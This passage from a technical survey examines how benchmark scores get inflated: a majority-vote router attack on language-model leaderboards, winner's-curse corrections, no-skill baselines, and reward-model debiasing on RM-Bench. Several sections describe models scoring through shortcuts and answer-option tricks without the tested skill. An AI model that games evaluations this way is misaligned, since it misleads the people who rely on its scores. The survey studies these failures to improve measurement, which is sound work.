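Separate accounts weaken the protection, since each one gets its own sequence of records. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) gives a required sample size that grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant has. A company that tests several private variants of a model, as some have done on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, has an advantage similar to that of a participant with several accounts.

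Blum and Hardt thought their result might explain why reusing a test set often does less harm than theory allows. Researchers who respond only when a model clearly beats the previous best are in effect running the Ladder. This explanation assumes that everyone agrees on which model is best.

### Several criteria, several winners

Many benchmarks publish scores by task, and users care about different tasks. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, studied what happens to the Ladder's protection in that case. In each round of their setup, a developer submits a model, a user requests a weighting of the criteria, and the benchmark reports the best score so far under that weighting.

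One of their examples has three models scored on two criteria, where lower scores mean fewer errors. The models score (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1). With equal weights, the second model beats the first, 0.4 to 0.5. With all the weight on the second criterion, the third model beats the second, 0.1 to 0.4. Each new model clearly beats all earlier ones under some weighting, although the third only ties the first under equal weights.

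Every record reveals something about the test items, so the number of possible records matters. Allouah and Duchi define "frontier capacity" as the length of the longest sequence of models in which each one beats all earlier ones by a fixed margin under some allowed weighting of the criteria. With only one allowed weighting, the capacity is small for the same reason that the Ladder can update only a limited number of times. If users can mix d criteria in any proportions, the capacity can grow exponentially with d.

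For any fixed number of criteria, the number of test items needed grows with log k, where k is the number of submissions, as it does with the ordinary Ladder. Once the number of criteria reaches a constant multiple of log k, the number of items needed grows with √k, and the benefit of tracking only the best model is gone. They call this change a phase transition. Going from a thousand submissions to a million multiplies √k by about 32 but only doubles log k, so the number of criteria that removes the benefit also only doubles. Publishing only the name of the approximate winner doesn't avoid the √k growth.

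Restricting the comparisons does help. If users can rank models on one criterion at a time but can't mix criteria, the √k penalty appears only when there are about as many criteria as submissions. Allouah and Duchi also designed a "Frontier Ladder", which keeps a model's results only if they clearly improve the best score under some allowed weighting, and adds noise to the results it keeps. When there are few criteria, it needs roughly the theoretical minimum number of items.

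They then ran the majority-vote attack on archived results from four language-model benchmarks, with real models in place of coin flips. For each benchmark, they chose two models that tended to fail on different items. Each submission was a "router" that randomly assigned every prompt to one of the two models. After thousands of submissions, a final router sent each prompt to the model that most of the retained routers had chosen.

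The attacker got one of two kinds of feedback. With scalar feedback, the benchmark published an overall score only when it set a new record. With Pareto feedback, it published a router's scores on all tasks unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on every task and better on at least one. Allouah and Duchi computed this feedback on one part of the items and held out another part. They repeated the attack 250 times with different splits, using 2,048 submissions for LiveBench and 32,768 for the others.

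| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused items | Score gap, Pareto | Score gap, scalar | False winners, Pareto | False winners, scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 6.36 | 3.86 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 10.54 | 7.22 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 4.62 | 2.00 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 11.93 | 3.48 | 100% | 61.2% |
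| Average | | | 8.36 | 4.14 | 95.2% | 48.5% |

The score gap is the largest difference, in percentage points, between the best published score and the best held-out score during an attack. The table gives its 90th percentile, so one attack in ten had a larger gap. A false winner is a final router that ranked first against the real models on the reused items but not on the held-out ones. No final router ranked first on the held-out items.

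Scalar feedback gave good protection on HELM Lite, which had the most items, but poor protection on LiveBench, which had only 204. Even on HELM Lite, there was almost no protection once the attacker could see results by task. Requiring a minimum improvement before publishing anything made false winners less common but did not eliminate them. A half-point margin on HELM Capabilities lowered the false-winner rate to 66.8% with Pareto feedback and 8.4% with scalar feedback. Large margins also hide real improvements.

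Allouah and Duchi say they don't know how often ordinary development runs into this problem. Their attacker selected two models for their complementary errors, submitted thousands of random routers and tried to exploit the feedback. A research team, by contrast, might try a few dozen variants that it expects to work. To find out how often the problem occurs, someone would have to trace which comparisons guided later models and check the resulting gains on fresh items.

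Still, the result matters for methods that target a known quirk. Reporting aligned, matched and reversed pairs separately gives developers three scores to watch instead of one, and the attack worked on HELM Capabilities with only five criteria.

### Picking the winner inflates its score

Scores can be too high even if nobody adjusts their model in response to test results. When many models have similar true accuracy, the one at the top of the leaderboard is probably both good and lucky, so its score overstates its true accuracy. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

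Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated its size on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks on which their snapshot had 173 entries. They did it by simulating smaller leaderboards:

1. Draw 268 tasks at random from the 500, allowing repeats, and rank all the entries on them.
2. Record how far the winner's score on this sample exceeds its score on all 500 tasks.
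3. Average this excess over 5,000 draws, and multiply by √(268/500) because scores on fewer tasks are noisier.

The draws use fewer than 500 tasks because the usual method, which draws as many tasks as the original set, is unreliable when several models are nearly tied. The correction lowered the scores of the two tied leaders by 0.90 points, from 79.2% to 78.3%. The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Thirteen entries were in a leading group that could not be confidently ranked from the test results.

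Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for inflation in the first-place score ranged from 0.09 points on WildBench to 3.86 on LiveBench's instruction-following test, which has only 50 tasks. Halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks.

Xu and colleagues tested the method by choosing the winner on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescoring that winner on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the first-place score from 2.38 points to 0.73. In a simulation based on SWE-bench Verified, where they knew the true scores, the error fell from 1.41 points to 0.21. The method doesn't cover adaptive submissions or selective reporting, and it can overcorrect when the real differences between models are about as large as the noise. It uses only leaderboard entries, so it can't account for variants that a developer tried but never submitted.

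Developers within a single team often try many prompts for the same model and report the best result. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies how this affects scores. In one simulation, every prompt had the same true accuracy of about 59.6%, and each team tested its prompts on 500 items. The best of 3 prompts scored 1.5 points too high on average, and the best of 50 scored 4.0 points too high. A team with 50 prompts beat a team with 3 prompts 94% of the time, although neither had a better system.

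Their correction, SIREN, starts after the search has ended. The developers freeze a shortlist of prompts and set aside new items for reporting. SIREN repeatedly splits those items in two, uses one half to weight the prompts and the other to score the weighted mixture, and averages the results. In the simulation, this kept the bias within 0.3 points.

The results on real prompts are harder to interpret. On maths and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of advanced knowledge, the best prompt's reported score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, while SIREN's averages were within 0.2 points of it. But the reference value was the expected score of SIREN's own weighted mixture of prompts, and SIREN's standard setting weights prompts almost equally. If one prompt has 40% accuracy and another has 30%, the better one gets a weight of about 52%. The best prompt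 should therefore beat the mixture even without luck.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix. When they compared each method with its own target, the average error was 0.22 points for reporting the best prompt and 0.24 for SIREN. This second comparison probably understates the winner's curse, because it treats accuracy on the observed items as the truth and so ignores any luck in them. The simulation is therefore better evidence of the inflation than either set of MMLU-Pro numbers, though it assumes the unfavourable case in which no prompt is better than another.

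For a debiasing method, the number of variants tried matters as much as the final score. A gain of 2 points on 500 items means little if it comes from the best of 50 settings and the baseline had only one.

### Gains that these methods cannot question

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split the fall in a model's accuracy from an old test to a freshly built one into three parts:

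old score − new score = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error

The adaptivity gap is the old score minus the model's true accuracy on the population behind the old test. It includes any adaptive overfitting. The distribution gap is the difference between the model's true accuracy on the old population and on the new one, which may contain harder items or a different mix. Sampling error comes from which items happen to be drawn for the new test. It is the easiest part to limit, since with 10,000 new items it stays within about 1 point at 95% confidence.

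There is no clear way to separate the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap with only one model, so Recht and colleagues compared many models developed over about a decade. If years of tuning had caused the drop, the newer models should have lost more accuracy on the new test set, but on ImageNet they lost slightly less.

A quirk of the population produces no adaptivity gap. In the invented example, fresh pairs with the same mix would show the same 7.6-point gain, apart from sampling error. With 70% aligned pairs, the distribution gap alone turns the gain into a loss.

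None of the corrections in this literature would flag such a gain. The Ladder would publish it, because 7.6 points is a clear improvement. Thresholdout compares accuracy on the training and holdout sets, and the two accuracies would agree if both sets had the same length confound. Xu and colleagues' resampled leaderboards have the confound too, as do both halves of every SIREN split. Even the invented model with the reversed bias would pass all of these checks.

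## Experiments with methods that have no skill

Researchers can check whether a model needed any skill to get its score by building a method that exploits the quirk but cannot do the task, and seeing how well it scores. This check is more direct than correcting for luck, which can't show whether skill was needed.

In the invented example, the method with no skill could be a rule that always picks the shorter response. The rule doesn't use the content of either response, yet it scores 70.0% on the test set with 30% aligned pairs, where the debiased model scored 66.6%. On the test set with 70% aligned pairs, the rule scores 30.0%.

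τ-bench gives AI agents customer-service tasks and mainly checks whether the company's database ends up in the right state. In some tasks, the agent should refuse a request, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket, and leave the database unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. Researchers have also got high scores on AlpacaEval, a chatbot leaderboard, with a model that gives every prompt the same reply.

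### How VQA-CP changed the answers

The main case is VQA-CP, a test of visual question answering. Models receive an image and a question such as "What color is the dog?" and usually choose from more than a thousand possible answers. In ordinary datasets, the most common answers to each type of question are the same in training and testing, so a model can learn that "tennis" is the usual answer to "What sport ...?" and do well on the test without looking at the images.

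Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, set out to stop this by giving the test different answers from the training data ("CP" stands for "changing priors"). They reorganised an existing dataset, VQA v2, in three steps:

1. They merged its training and validation questions.
2. They grouped questions that had the same opening words and the same correct answer. Questions about a white dog and a white plate went into one group, and a question about a black dog went into another.
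3. They put each whole group into either the training set or the test set, while trying to make sure that words in the test also appeared in training. About a third of the data went into the test.

A model that had memorised the usual answers did badly on VQA-CP. A method that always gives the most common training answer for a question's opening words scored 32.06% on VQA v2 but only 8.76% on VQA-CP. MCB, the model that won the 2016 VQA Challenge, fell from 59.71% to 36.33%.

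However, the new split created its own quirk by making answers that are common in training rare in the test, and vice versa. For example, if the "yes" answers to questions beginning "Is there a" go into training, the "no" answers go into the test. A few "no" answers still appear in training, because each question has about ten human answers and people disagree.

Anyone who knows this can estimate how common each answer is in the test set. Suppose 95% of the training answers to one type of question are "yes" and 5% are "no". Weighting each answer by 1 divided by its training share gives "no" a probability of 95%.

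### Random answers that beat trained models

Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, measured how much of a VQA-CP score could come from this pattern. They compared random guessing with trained models, and held out 8,000 training questions to test each method on familiar ("in-domain") answer patterns. All figures are percentages.

| Method | In-domain, all questions | Test, yes/no | Test, number | Test, other |
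|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers, training distribution | 37.62 | 25.87 | 9.27 | 2.57 |
| Random answers, inverted distribution | 24.35 | 83.25 | 49.30 | 0.02 |
| Ordinary trained model | 64.73 | 42.98 | 12.18 | 43.95 |
| Same model with its top answer masked | 30.90 | 82.44 | 27.63 | 22.26 |
| Learned-Mixin+H, the best published method overall | not reported | 72.58 | 31.12 | 46.97 |

Guessing at random from the inverted answer distribution beat every published method on yes/no and number questions, although it used no images and only the first few words of each question. It failed on the other questions, which have too many possible answers for guessing to work. Its overall score was 31.81%, far below Learned-Mixin+H's 52.01%. But Teney and colleagues point out that a simple classifier can identify the type of answer a question needs with over 99% accuracy. A developer could therefore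 guess on the yes/no and number questions and use a trained model for the rest.

Masking, which is almost as crude, takes an ordinary trained model, discards its top-ranked answer and uses the next one. On yes/no questions this raised accuracy from 43% to 82%, because the top-ranked answer was usually the one that was common in training. In-domain accuracy fell by more than half.

These results date from 2020, but VQA-CP is still in use. *Integrating Object Interaction Self-Attention and GAN-Based Debiasing for Visual Question Answering* (2025) describes the two versions of VQA-CP as the main benchmarks for studying bias in visual question answering models.

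### Three practices that inflated the scores

Teney and colleagues found that most methods for VQA-CP relied on how its designers had built the benchmark. Some discouraged any answer that a model could predict from the question alone. Others used the opening words by which the designers had grouped the questions. These methods suit a test in which the opening words mislead, but many would need considerable rework if the bias came from the images, for example.

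Nearly all developers also chose their settings on the test set, since VQA-CP has no official validation set. This is worse than ordinary adaptive overfitting. When training and test data come from the same source, settings that suit one tend to suit the other. On VQA-CP, the best settings for each can differ sharply, so developers who see the test scores tend to choose models that reverse the training pattern. Settings and stopping times greatly affected the yes/no and number scores. A model could score best early in training, because further training fits it to answers that are wrong on the test set.

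The usual check for side effects did not detect the damage. Developers trained a method on VQA-CP, reported its test score, and then retrained it on VQA v2 to see whether it still worked on ordinary data. But VQA v2 pairs each question with two images that lead to different answers, so its answers are more balanced and the method has less of a pattern to reverse. The retrained model can therefore work well on ordinary data even when the model that produced the VQA-CP score does not.

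Teney and colleagues showed this with their own simple debiasing method, which pairs training questions with random images and penalises the model for giving the correct answer a high score when it lacks the evidence for that answer. With a strong penalty, the model scored 55.37% on the full VQA-CP test, higher than every published method. The same model lost 10.5 points on in-domain questions, but after retraining on VQA v2 the loss was only 2.7 points.

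### A small gain that looked real

Teney and colleagues also tried a milder penalty on models trained only on the "other" questions, where guessing is nearly useless. The setting with the highest test accuracy raised it from 45.96% to 47.95% and lowered in-domain accuracy by 2.25 points. An even milder setting raised test accuracy by 1.89 points and lowered in-domain accuracy by 1.62. They interpreted the small in-domain loss as a sign that the model had become better at generalising.

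This is plausible, though a gain and a loss of similar size could also mean that the model got better at one kind of question and worse at another. Two earlier methods from Teney's group give clearer evidence because they improved both in-domain and test accuracy, whereas a method that only reversed the training pattern would have lost accuracy in-domain. One, gradient supervision, raised in-domain accuracy from 54.74% to 56.10% and test accuracy from 43.33% to 44.70%. The other, which seeks out extra data while answering, gained 1.33 points in-domain and 3.16 on the test.

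Yes/no and number questions dominate the overall score, so gains like these are easy to overlook. Teney and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the "other" questions separately and testing the same trained model on both in-domain and shifted data.

### Replacing the useful ingredient with noise

A random guesser shows what score is possible without skill, but not why a particular method improved. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) explained why two methods improved, using something like a placebo trial.

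HINT and SCR train a model to base its answers on the parts of an image that human annotators marked as relevant to the question. Both methods had raised VQA-CP accuracy by 8 to 10 points. To test whether the gains came from relying on the right parts of the image, Shrestha and colleagues kept the training procedure but replaced the human cues with wrong ones.

| Cues used in training | HINT, test accuracy | SCR, test accuracy |
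|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary model) | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Regions that people marked as relevant | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Regions that people marked as irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random regions | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random regions, redrawn on every pass through the data | 48.1 | 49.2 |

The differences between the cues were not statistically significant. More persuasively, they were at most 0.2 points, compared with gains of 8 or 9 points over the ordinary model. Models trained on human cues and models trained on wrong ones also tended to get the same questions right, with an overlap of about 90% or more.

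Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the extra training helped by making the models forget the common training answers. Accuracy on the VQA-CP training set fell from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%, depending on the method and cues. To test this explanation, they dropped the cues and added a penalty that pushed the scores of all answers, including the correct one, towards zero. Applying the penalty to a fixed 1% of the data gave a test accuracy of 48.9%.

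Models trained with the human cues based more of their correct answers on relevant regions than models trained with the wrong cues did, but the share was still only 30% for HINT and 20% for SCR. This difference didn't measurably improve their scores.

The same control would work for a length-debiased reward model. Its developers could repeat the training with a random number in place of each response's length. If the benchmark score rose just as much, removing the length preference could not explain the gain.

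### A successor with nine shifts

VQA-CP changes only the link between a question's opening words and its answer. Si, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, built VQA-VS to test nine such links at once. These links involve keywords in the question, objects in the image, or a combination. For example, the word "banana" in a question may lead a model to answer "yellow".

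Si and colleagues left the training data in its natural proportions. For each link, they grouped the test questions that shared a feature, such as the same keyword, and kept the questions with rare answers. This avoids the artificial reversal in VQA-CP. They also included ordinary validation and test sets, so developers can choose settings without seeing the shifted questions and check the same trained model for side effects.

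Methods that had done well on VQA-CP mostly stopped helping. In the table, LMH stands for Learned-Mixin+H, and the first five rows use UpDn as the underlying model.

| Model | VQA-CP | Average of nine VQA-VS tests | VQA-VS, in-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn, no debiasing | 41.57 | 46.80 | 65.20 |
| UpDn with LMH | 52.01 | 45.85 | 56.89 |
| UpDn with SSL | 57.59 | 45.62 | 64.81 |
| UpDn with LPF, weaker setting | 52.07 | 45.03 | 62.73 |
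| UpDn with LPF, stronger setting | 55.67 | 43.31 | 54.72 |
| LXMERT, no debiasing | 47.19 | 53.70 | 72.21 |

LMH gained over 10 points on VQA-CP, but only 0.9 on the VQA-VS test that shifts the same link between a question's opening words and its answer. Strengthening LPF raised its VQA-CP score but lowered its average on the nine new tests. LXMERT, which was pretrained on a large collection of images and text, scored higher than every debiased model on all nine tests, although most of those models beat it on VQA-CP.

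SSL's result also depended on which questions Si and colleagues used to select models. SSL beat UpDn by 0.24 points when they used the shifted test questions, but lost by 1.18 points when they used ordinary validation questions. This 1.42-point difference is small compared with SSL's 16-point gain on VQA-CP, so selecting models on the new tests could not restore most of that gain.

### Answering without the question

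Gururangan and colleagues' classifier also lacked the skill being tested, because it was never given the first sentence of each SNLI item. Poliak and colleagues tried the same approach on ten language inference datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018). According to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019), their classifier did better on six of them than always guessing the most common label.

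Multiple-choice tests have a similar weakness. TruthfulQA tests whether language models repeat common misconceptions, and its original multiple-choice version offered one correct answer and several wrong ones. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Turner and Kurzeja (2025) hid the questions and used two test-taking tricks. The first was to eliminate any answer that, if true, would make another answer true as well, since only one can be correct. The second was to pick the odd one out, because the wrong answers are often paraphrases of each other. They calculated that the tricks could reach 79.6% accuracy. A language model applying the tricks scored about 67%, compared with about 22% for random guessing.

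TruthfulQA's designers responded with a version that has only two answers per question. In *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, they argue that models had probably not been exploiting the flaw much. If the extra options had given models useful clues, capable models should have scored higher on the old version, but nearly all scored higher on the new one. This is fairly weak evidence, because guessing between two answers is much easier than guessing among five or six.

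The answer options in the new version also contain clues. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model on the answer options alone, and it chose correctly 83% of the time. Some of that success may come from knowledge, since a language model can sometimes recognise a true statement without seeing the question.

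In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) removed that possibility. Their classifier uses only six features of an answer's form, such as its length and how many negations and hedges it contains. It labelled 68.9% of individual answers correctly, where chance is 50%. About 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones. Some of this difference is expected in a test about misconceptions, where "no" is often the right reply, but the classifier still has no information about the topics.

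Namjoo and colleagues found a larger clue in HaluEval, a test of whether models can spot made-up answers. The false answers average 11.2 words, while the accurate ones average 2.3. Another benchmark, HaluBench, has the same clue in 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples, which were copied from HaluEval.

Clues like these also carry over to held-out items from the same source, as they did on VSI-Bench. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only model on the public questions of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with all the images removed. On the held-out test, it beat every leading image-reading model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

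### Repairs and low scores

Chandak and colleagues also tested GoldenSwag, a cleaned subset of a commonsense test called HellaSwag. GoldenSwag's designers had kept items that models found harder to answer from the options alone. A classifier trained on the options scored 93% on the cleaned version and 87% on the original. The cleaning made the options less useful to models that were only prompted, but left even stronger clues for a model that could learn from examples.

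Brown and colleagues found a similar gap between prompting and training. Without images, their language model scored about 25% on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench and on MMStar, which its designers had filtered to require vision. Training the model on other test items then raised its score by 13.6 points on VSI-Bench and 5.4 on MMStar. A low score from one no-skill method is therefore weak evidence that a test is sound, because a different method may find clues the first one missed.

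Deleting the most predictable questions can help. Brown and colleagues used hand-written filters to remove 54% of VSI-Bench's questions. A video model trained on similar questions scored 12.4 points higher with the video than without it on the full test, and 16.7 points higher on the filtered test. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap unchanged. But the filters also changed the mix of question types, so the smaller test isn't a direct replacement for the original.

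### What a model can do and what it does

A high score from a no-skill method proves that the score is possible without the skill, but not that any other model got its score that way. Gururangan and colleagues tried to find out whether other models did by splitting SNLI's test items according to whether their no-skill classifier had labelled them correctly. The best of three full models, which saw both sentences, scored 93.4% on the items the classifier got right and 72.7% on those it got wrong. They concluded that full models rely heavily on the clues the classifier used. The gap supports this conclusion, but a model that used only those clues would have got almost all of the second group wrong.

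Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, ran a more direct test. They selected items that a simple model had got right, usually because of clues in the second sentence, and rewrote the first sentence so that the correct label changed. In one item, the second sentence is about a girl riding her ox in a desert. It was false given the original first sentence, in which she was in a green field, but true given the edited version, in which she was in the Sahara.

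The edits to the first sentence changed the correct answer, so a model that ignored that sentence would give its old answer and be wrong. The full model got about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI items right, and did worst, at 42%, when the correct answer changed from "might be true" to "must be true". It was clearly using both sentences, but clues in the second probably still had some influence, since the same model got 91% of ordinary SNLI items right. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covers more tasks and finds that some full models rely on such clues, depending on the task and the data.

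Rankings can also hold up despite a serious flaw in the benchmark. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, ranked language models on an ordinary multiple-choice test and on a contrast set that penalises models for ignoring the question. The rankings agreed closely, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.91 in two setups. No model owed its position mainly to being unusually good at exploiting the answer options, though all of them may have benefited by similar amounts.

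Namjoo and colleagues got a similar result after removing 314 of TruthfulQA's 790 pairs, which lowered their six-feature classifier's score to 52.2%. The ranking of 14 open-weight models on the remaining pairs correlated at 0.915 with the ranking on the full set. Some agreement was inevitable because the full set contains the remaining pairs.

A strong model may still have some skill at a test when it can't see the questions. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 language models only the answer options. All of them beat chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a school science test. The researchers read 180 of the models' written explanations. Some described shallow tricks, such as picking the only option that wasn't a kitchen item. More often the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to guess the missing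 question. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the real one 83% of the time if it got the item right and 9% of the time if it got the item wrong.

The explanations may not reflect how the models chose, and some models may have seen the test during training. But inferring a science question from its possible answers takes knowledge of science, so part of GPT-5's score probably reflects the skill that ARC is meant to test. This objection doesn't apply to a random guesser or to a method that uses six features of an answer's form.

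## Reward models debiased for length and format: gains where style misleads

A rule with no skill can get a perfect score on one third of RM-Bench. Two recent debiasing methods, SteerRM and patterning, report their largest gains on that third.

### How RM-Bench separates style from substance

Liu and colleagues built RM-Bench from 1,327 prompts: 529 in maths, 441 in safety, 228 in code and 129 in general chat. Each prompt has a right response and a wrong one. In most cases GPT-4o wrote both, so a reward model can't succeed by favouring the stronger chatbot's responses. For chat, the researchers had GPT-4o insert factual errors into its own correct answers. For maths and code, they sampled several answers and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed. For safety, a refusal is the right response to harmful prompts but the wrong one to prompts that only sound alarming, such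 as a question about killing an enemy in a video game.

GPT-4o also rewrote the responses so that each has three versions: a concise summary, a detailed answer in plain text, and a detailed answer with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. In chat, the right responses average 40, 351 and 423 tokens (pieces of words) in these styles. Pairing each version of the right response with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt.

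| | Wrong: concise | Wrong: detailed | Wrong: detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right: concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Right: detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Right: detailed with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The Easy split holds the aligned items, Normal the matched ones and Hard the reversed ones.

A rule that always picks the plainer style, and guesses at random when the styles match, scores 100% on Hard, 50% on Normal and 0% on Easy, for 50% overall. A rule that always picks the richer style gets the same overall score, with the Easy and Hard scores swapped. Both rules do no better overall than random guessing, and the overall score doesn't show which style a rule prefers.

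Some real models behave somewhat like the plain-style rule. Among the 20 best models that Liu and colleagues listed in 2024, SOLAR-10.7B had the highest accuracy on Hard, 69.4%, but scored only 57.5% on Easy and came 14th overall. The top model overall, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on Easy and 46.6% on Hard.

Liu and colleagues have some evidence that Hard accuracy on RM-Bench matters in use. They compared four reward models trained on different preference datasets, and the ones with higher Hard accuracy in chat produced chatbots whose ratings depended less on style. But those four models are older than RM-Bench, so nobody had tuned them to it. A high Hard score is weaker evidence of the same benefit when developers have tuned a model to raise it.

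Responses in the Normal split are not perfectly matched for length. In chat, the detailed wrong responses are on average about 16% longer than the detailed right ones. A model that merely stops rewarding length could therefore gain a little on Normal too.

### SteerRM: switching off formatting features

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, tried to remove the preference for Markdown without retraining the reward model. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that redescribe a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Public autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B list 131,072 features for each layer of the model. The method has three steps:

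1. GPT-4.1 mini writes answers with Markdown, and then a copy of each with the same words but no markup. The researchers keep 500 such pairs.
2. The reward model reads both versions. The researchers select the ten features whose activity rises most strongly and consistently when Markdown is present. One of these features responds to the double asterisks that mark bold text.
3. Whenever the reward model scores a response, the method sets those ten features to zero, rebuilds the internal activity from the remaining features and lets the model finish.

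Across six reward models, Hard accuracy rose by 3.4 to 10.3 points, averaging 7.3. Easy accuracy fell by an average of 5.1 points, and Normal accuracy fell in all six models, by an average of 1.0 point. This pattern is consistent with a method that weakens one preference with a small loss of accuracy, and it gives no evidence that the models judge responses better.

Sun and colleagues also repeated the second step with 500 pairs of Markdown and plain-text responses from RM-Bench itself. They compared both versions and a cruder method on Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. The cruder method measures how the model's internal activity differs on average between Markdown and plain text, then subtracts that difference.

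| Method | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 88.9 | 74.9 | 47.3 | 70.3 |
| SteerRM, features from independent pairs | 83.9 | 74.1 | 56.5 | 71.5 |
| SteerRM, features from RM-Bench pairs | 82.0 | 74.4 | 60.5 | 72.3 |
| Crude subtraction | 20.8 | 54.0 | 81.5 | 52.1 |

Using RM-Bench's own text raised the Hard gain from 9.2 points to 13.2. No answers leaked, since the method only compares versions of a response that differ in formatting. The extra 4 points could come from a closer match to RM-Bench's formatting, but they could also be noise in the choice of features. The RM-Bench pairs changed three of the ten features. Doubling the number of independent pairs to 1,000 changed only one, yet the Hard gain fell to 6.8.

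The crude method has the highest Hard score in the table but is close to a model with no skill. Like the plain-style rule, it scores far below 50% on Easy and just above 50% on Normal.

Sun and colleagues also took the features they had found in the Skywork model and suppressed them in another reward model, Tulu. Hard accuracy rose by 28.4 points, compared with 10.3 when they used features found in Tulu itself. They count this as successful transfer, but Normal accuracy fell from 73.8% to 63.4% and the overall score dropped by 6.5 points.

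They also tested for a bias towards politeness. Adding phrases such as "glad to help" to the wrong answers in 200 maths and code pairs lowered the Skywork model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%. Suppressing politeness features raised it to 66.0%. A model that had learned to mark down polite answers would also do well on this test. To rule that out, the researchers would have had to add the phrases to the right answers as well.

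### Patterning: reweighting the training data

Patterning is the reweighting method that Wang and colleagues used. It works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary reward model. The researchers used Gemma 2 9B and 74,508 pairs from Skywork-Reward-Preference v0.2, a public dataset.
2. Sample 400 slightly altered copies of the model by adding noise to its parameters while keeping it good at its training task.
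3. Record each copy's loss, a measure of error, on the three RM-Bench splits and on the training pairs. If the copies that do well on some training pair tend to do badly on Hard, giving that pair more weight should make Hard accuracy worse.
4. Set a target for the three losses. The main version uses (2, −1, −2) for Easy, Normal and Hard, which means raising the loss on Easy and lowering it on the other two.
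5. Compute the smallest changes to the training weights that should move the losses in those proportions.
6. Train a new reward model with the new weights. Some weights come out negative, and for those pairs the researchers swap the chosen and rejected responses.

The estimate in the third step is a covariance, which Wang and colleagues call a susceptibility:

susceptibility = −Cov(loss on the split, loss on the pair − average training loss)

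A positive value means that giving the pair more weight should raise the split's loss. The theory covers only small changes in the weights, and the actual changes are large. The researchers therefore used it to decide whether to raise or lower each weight, and found a workable strength for the changes by trying several.

Wang and colleagues say they used RM-Bench both to set the target and to measure the result. They also looked at RewardBench 2, which has independent prompts, when they chose the target and the strength, so they call it a validation benchmark rather than a held-out one. The new model has probably not memorised answers, because three average losses contain little information about individual items. They can still reveal the design of the test, because each average corresponds to one of the benchmark's splits.

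A second version treats the two kinds of safety prompt as separate categories and gives each of the five categories its own Easy, Normal and Hard target, for fifteen targets in total. The figures are averages over five training runs.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Patterning, three targets | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
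| Patterning, fifteen targets | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

The fall on Easy with three targets was intended. The target was also meant to lower the loss on Normal, but accuracy there fell slightly. The score on RewardBench 2 fell by 1.4 points.

With fifteen targets, the overall RM-Bench score rose by 1.7 points and the RewardBench 2 score fell by 4.3. Overfitting to RM-Bench would produce this pattern, since the fifteen targets describe that benchmark in more detail. But the fifteen-target version also swapped the labels of 18.1% of training pairs, compared with 5.3% for the three-target version, and the extra swaps alone could have harmed the model. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. A fresh test might show a larger loss, because the researchers had already used RewardBench 2 to choose their settings.

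SteerRM's best result with independent pairs, on Tulu, changed RM-Bench scores by −5.5 on Easy, −0.2 on Normal and +10.3 on Hard, almost the same as the fifteen-target result. SteerRM needs no training, whereas computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on high-end graphics processors. Sun and colleagues did not test SteerRM on RewardBench 2, so we don't know whether it also lowers scores there.

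### Is patterning just a length penalty?

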